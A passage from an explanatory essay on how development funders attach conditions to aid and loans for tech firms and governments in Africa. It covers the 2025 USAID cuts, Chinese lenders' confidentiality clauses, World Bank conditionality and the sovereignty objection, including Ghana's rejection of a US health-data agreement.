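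There seems to be no comparable test of conditions on private technology companies. A funder could run one cheaply by lending to 100 small companies and choosing half at random for unannounced checks of how they handle customers' data. Until someone does, the governance studies justify only modest expectations. They suggest that conditions work better when the recipient already wants the change, when payment follows the result, and while money is still on offer.

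### Less aid, and money with fewer rules

Aid money has become scarcer. In March 2025 the US government cancelled 83 percent of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency, according to DroneXL (2025). Any clauses on audits or data in those contracts lost most of their force when the payments stopped. Aid groups in Rwanda lost about $200 million to the cuts, Michigan Public reports. The full Zipline award, if spread evenly, would give each of the five countries $10 million a year. Britain also plans to reduce its aid to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027.

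A company or government that dislikes one funder's rules may find another funder. In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 73 agreements in 52 countries for "safe city" camera systems from the Chinese company Huawei. Chinese state banks have financed several such systems. Their loans set strict commercial terms, usually including a requirement to buy from Chinese companies, but few conditions on how the police use the cameras. *How China Lends* (Gelpern and colleagues, 2021) analysed 100 contracts and found that every contract in the sample that a Chinese state-owned lender signed after 2014 contained or referred to a broad confidentiality clause. Such clauses can keep citizens from learning what their government promised.

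Competition may also soften other lenders' terms. Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, used data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to loans for countries that China also assisted, an estimated 15 percent fewer for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. This is a correlation, and countries that attract Chinese money may differ in other ways.

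Private investors can be just as undemanding. Many phone lenders raised their money from venture capital funds, which care mainly about growth and repayment. Development lenders have the most influence over companies that commercial investors consider too risky, but they lose much of that influence once those companies succeed.

### The sovereignty objection

When a funder in Washington or Brussels sets a company's rules, the people whom the company photographs, lends to or flies over can't vote the funder out. Critics have made this objection since the 1980s, when the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund required borrowers to cut subsidies and sell state companies. At the World Bank's main lending arm, the United States holds about 16 percent of the votes and Nigeria less than 1 percent.

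Critics also argue that conditions damage democracy inside the country. A finance minister who needs a lender's next payment has reason to put the lender's demands ahead of parliament's, and voters who dislike the resulting law can't tell whom to blame. Funders also have their own interests. The State Department official who announced the Zipline award said one aim was to "champion American businesses". Funders' priorities can change, as they did in 2025, after an election in which Rwandans and Ghanaians have no vote. Laws that outsiders demand also often become the hollow copies that Pritchett and colleagues describe.

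In 2026 Ghana's cabinet rejected a $109 million American health agreement because of its terms on sensitive health data, national sovereignty, Ghana's financial commitments and the powers of the country's Food and Drugs Authority (Ghanamma's *US Seeks to Amend or Remove Disputed Clauses in $109m Health Deal* (2026)). The funder's terms would have restricted this local regulator.

Defenders of conditions reply that governments accept them freely, and Ghana's refusal supports this. President John Mahama said in October that the United States had asked to discuss revising or removing the disputed clauses. Courts can also intervene. In December 2025 a Kenyan judge suspended the data-sharing part of a similar American agreement after a consumer group sued. But refusing is harder for a government that can't pay its nurses. A government's consent is also poor evidence of its citizens' consent where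 elections are not free.

A better reply is that funders are responsible for what they buy. Europe would not be governing Niger if it declined to pay for a wiretapping centre, and taxpayers may reasonably refuse to finance a company that abuses people. This justifies limits on the funded equipment and the funded company. It is a weaker defence of the data protection condition on Nigeria's loan, which led to a law binding companies that had nothing to do with the loan. The best defence of that condition is that Nigerian campaigners had wanted such a law for years and Nigeria's parliament passed it.

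Defenders also point out that removing the funder would not necessarily put citizens in charge. Google would still decide which lenders reach most phones, drone makers could still ground aircraft across a country, and AI companies would still choose which countries may buy their models. By comparison, a development bank publishes its standards, gives borrowing governments some votes and hears complaints. The comparison is fair, but it only makes the bank a less bad outside ruler than some others and doesn't give it a right to rule.

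Funders could meet much of the objection by publishing every condition, limiting it to the project they are paying for, letting the local regulator judge compliance, and setting a date when it expires. Malawi's drone zone came close to this. The country's aviation authority vetted every flight alongside UNICEF, national rules applied throughout, and the zone was meant to run for only one or two years.
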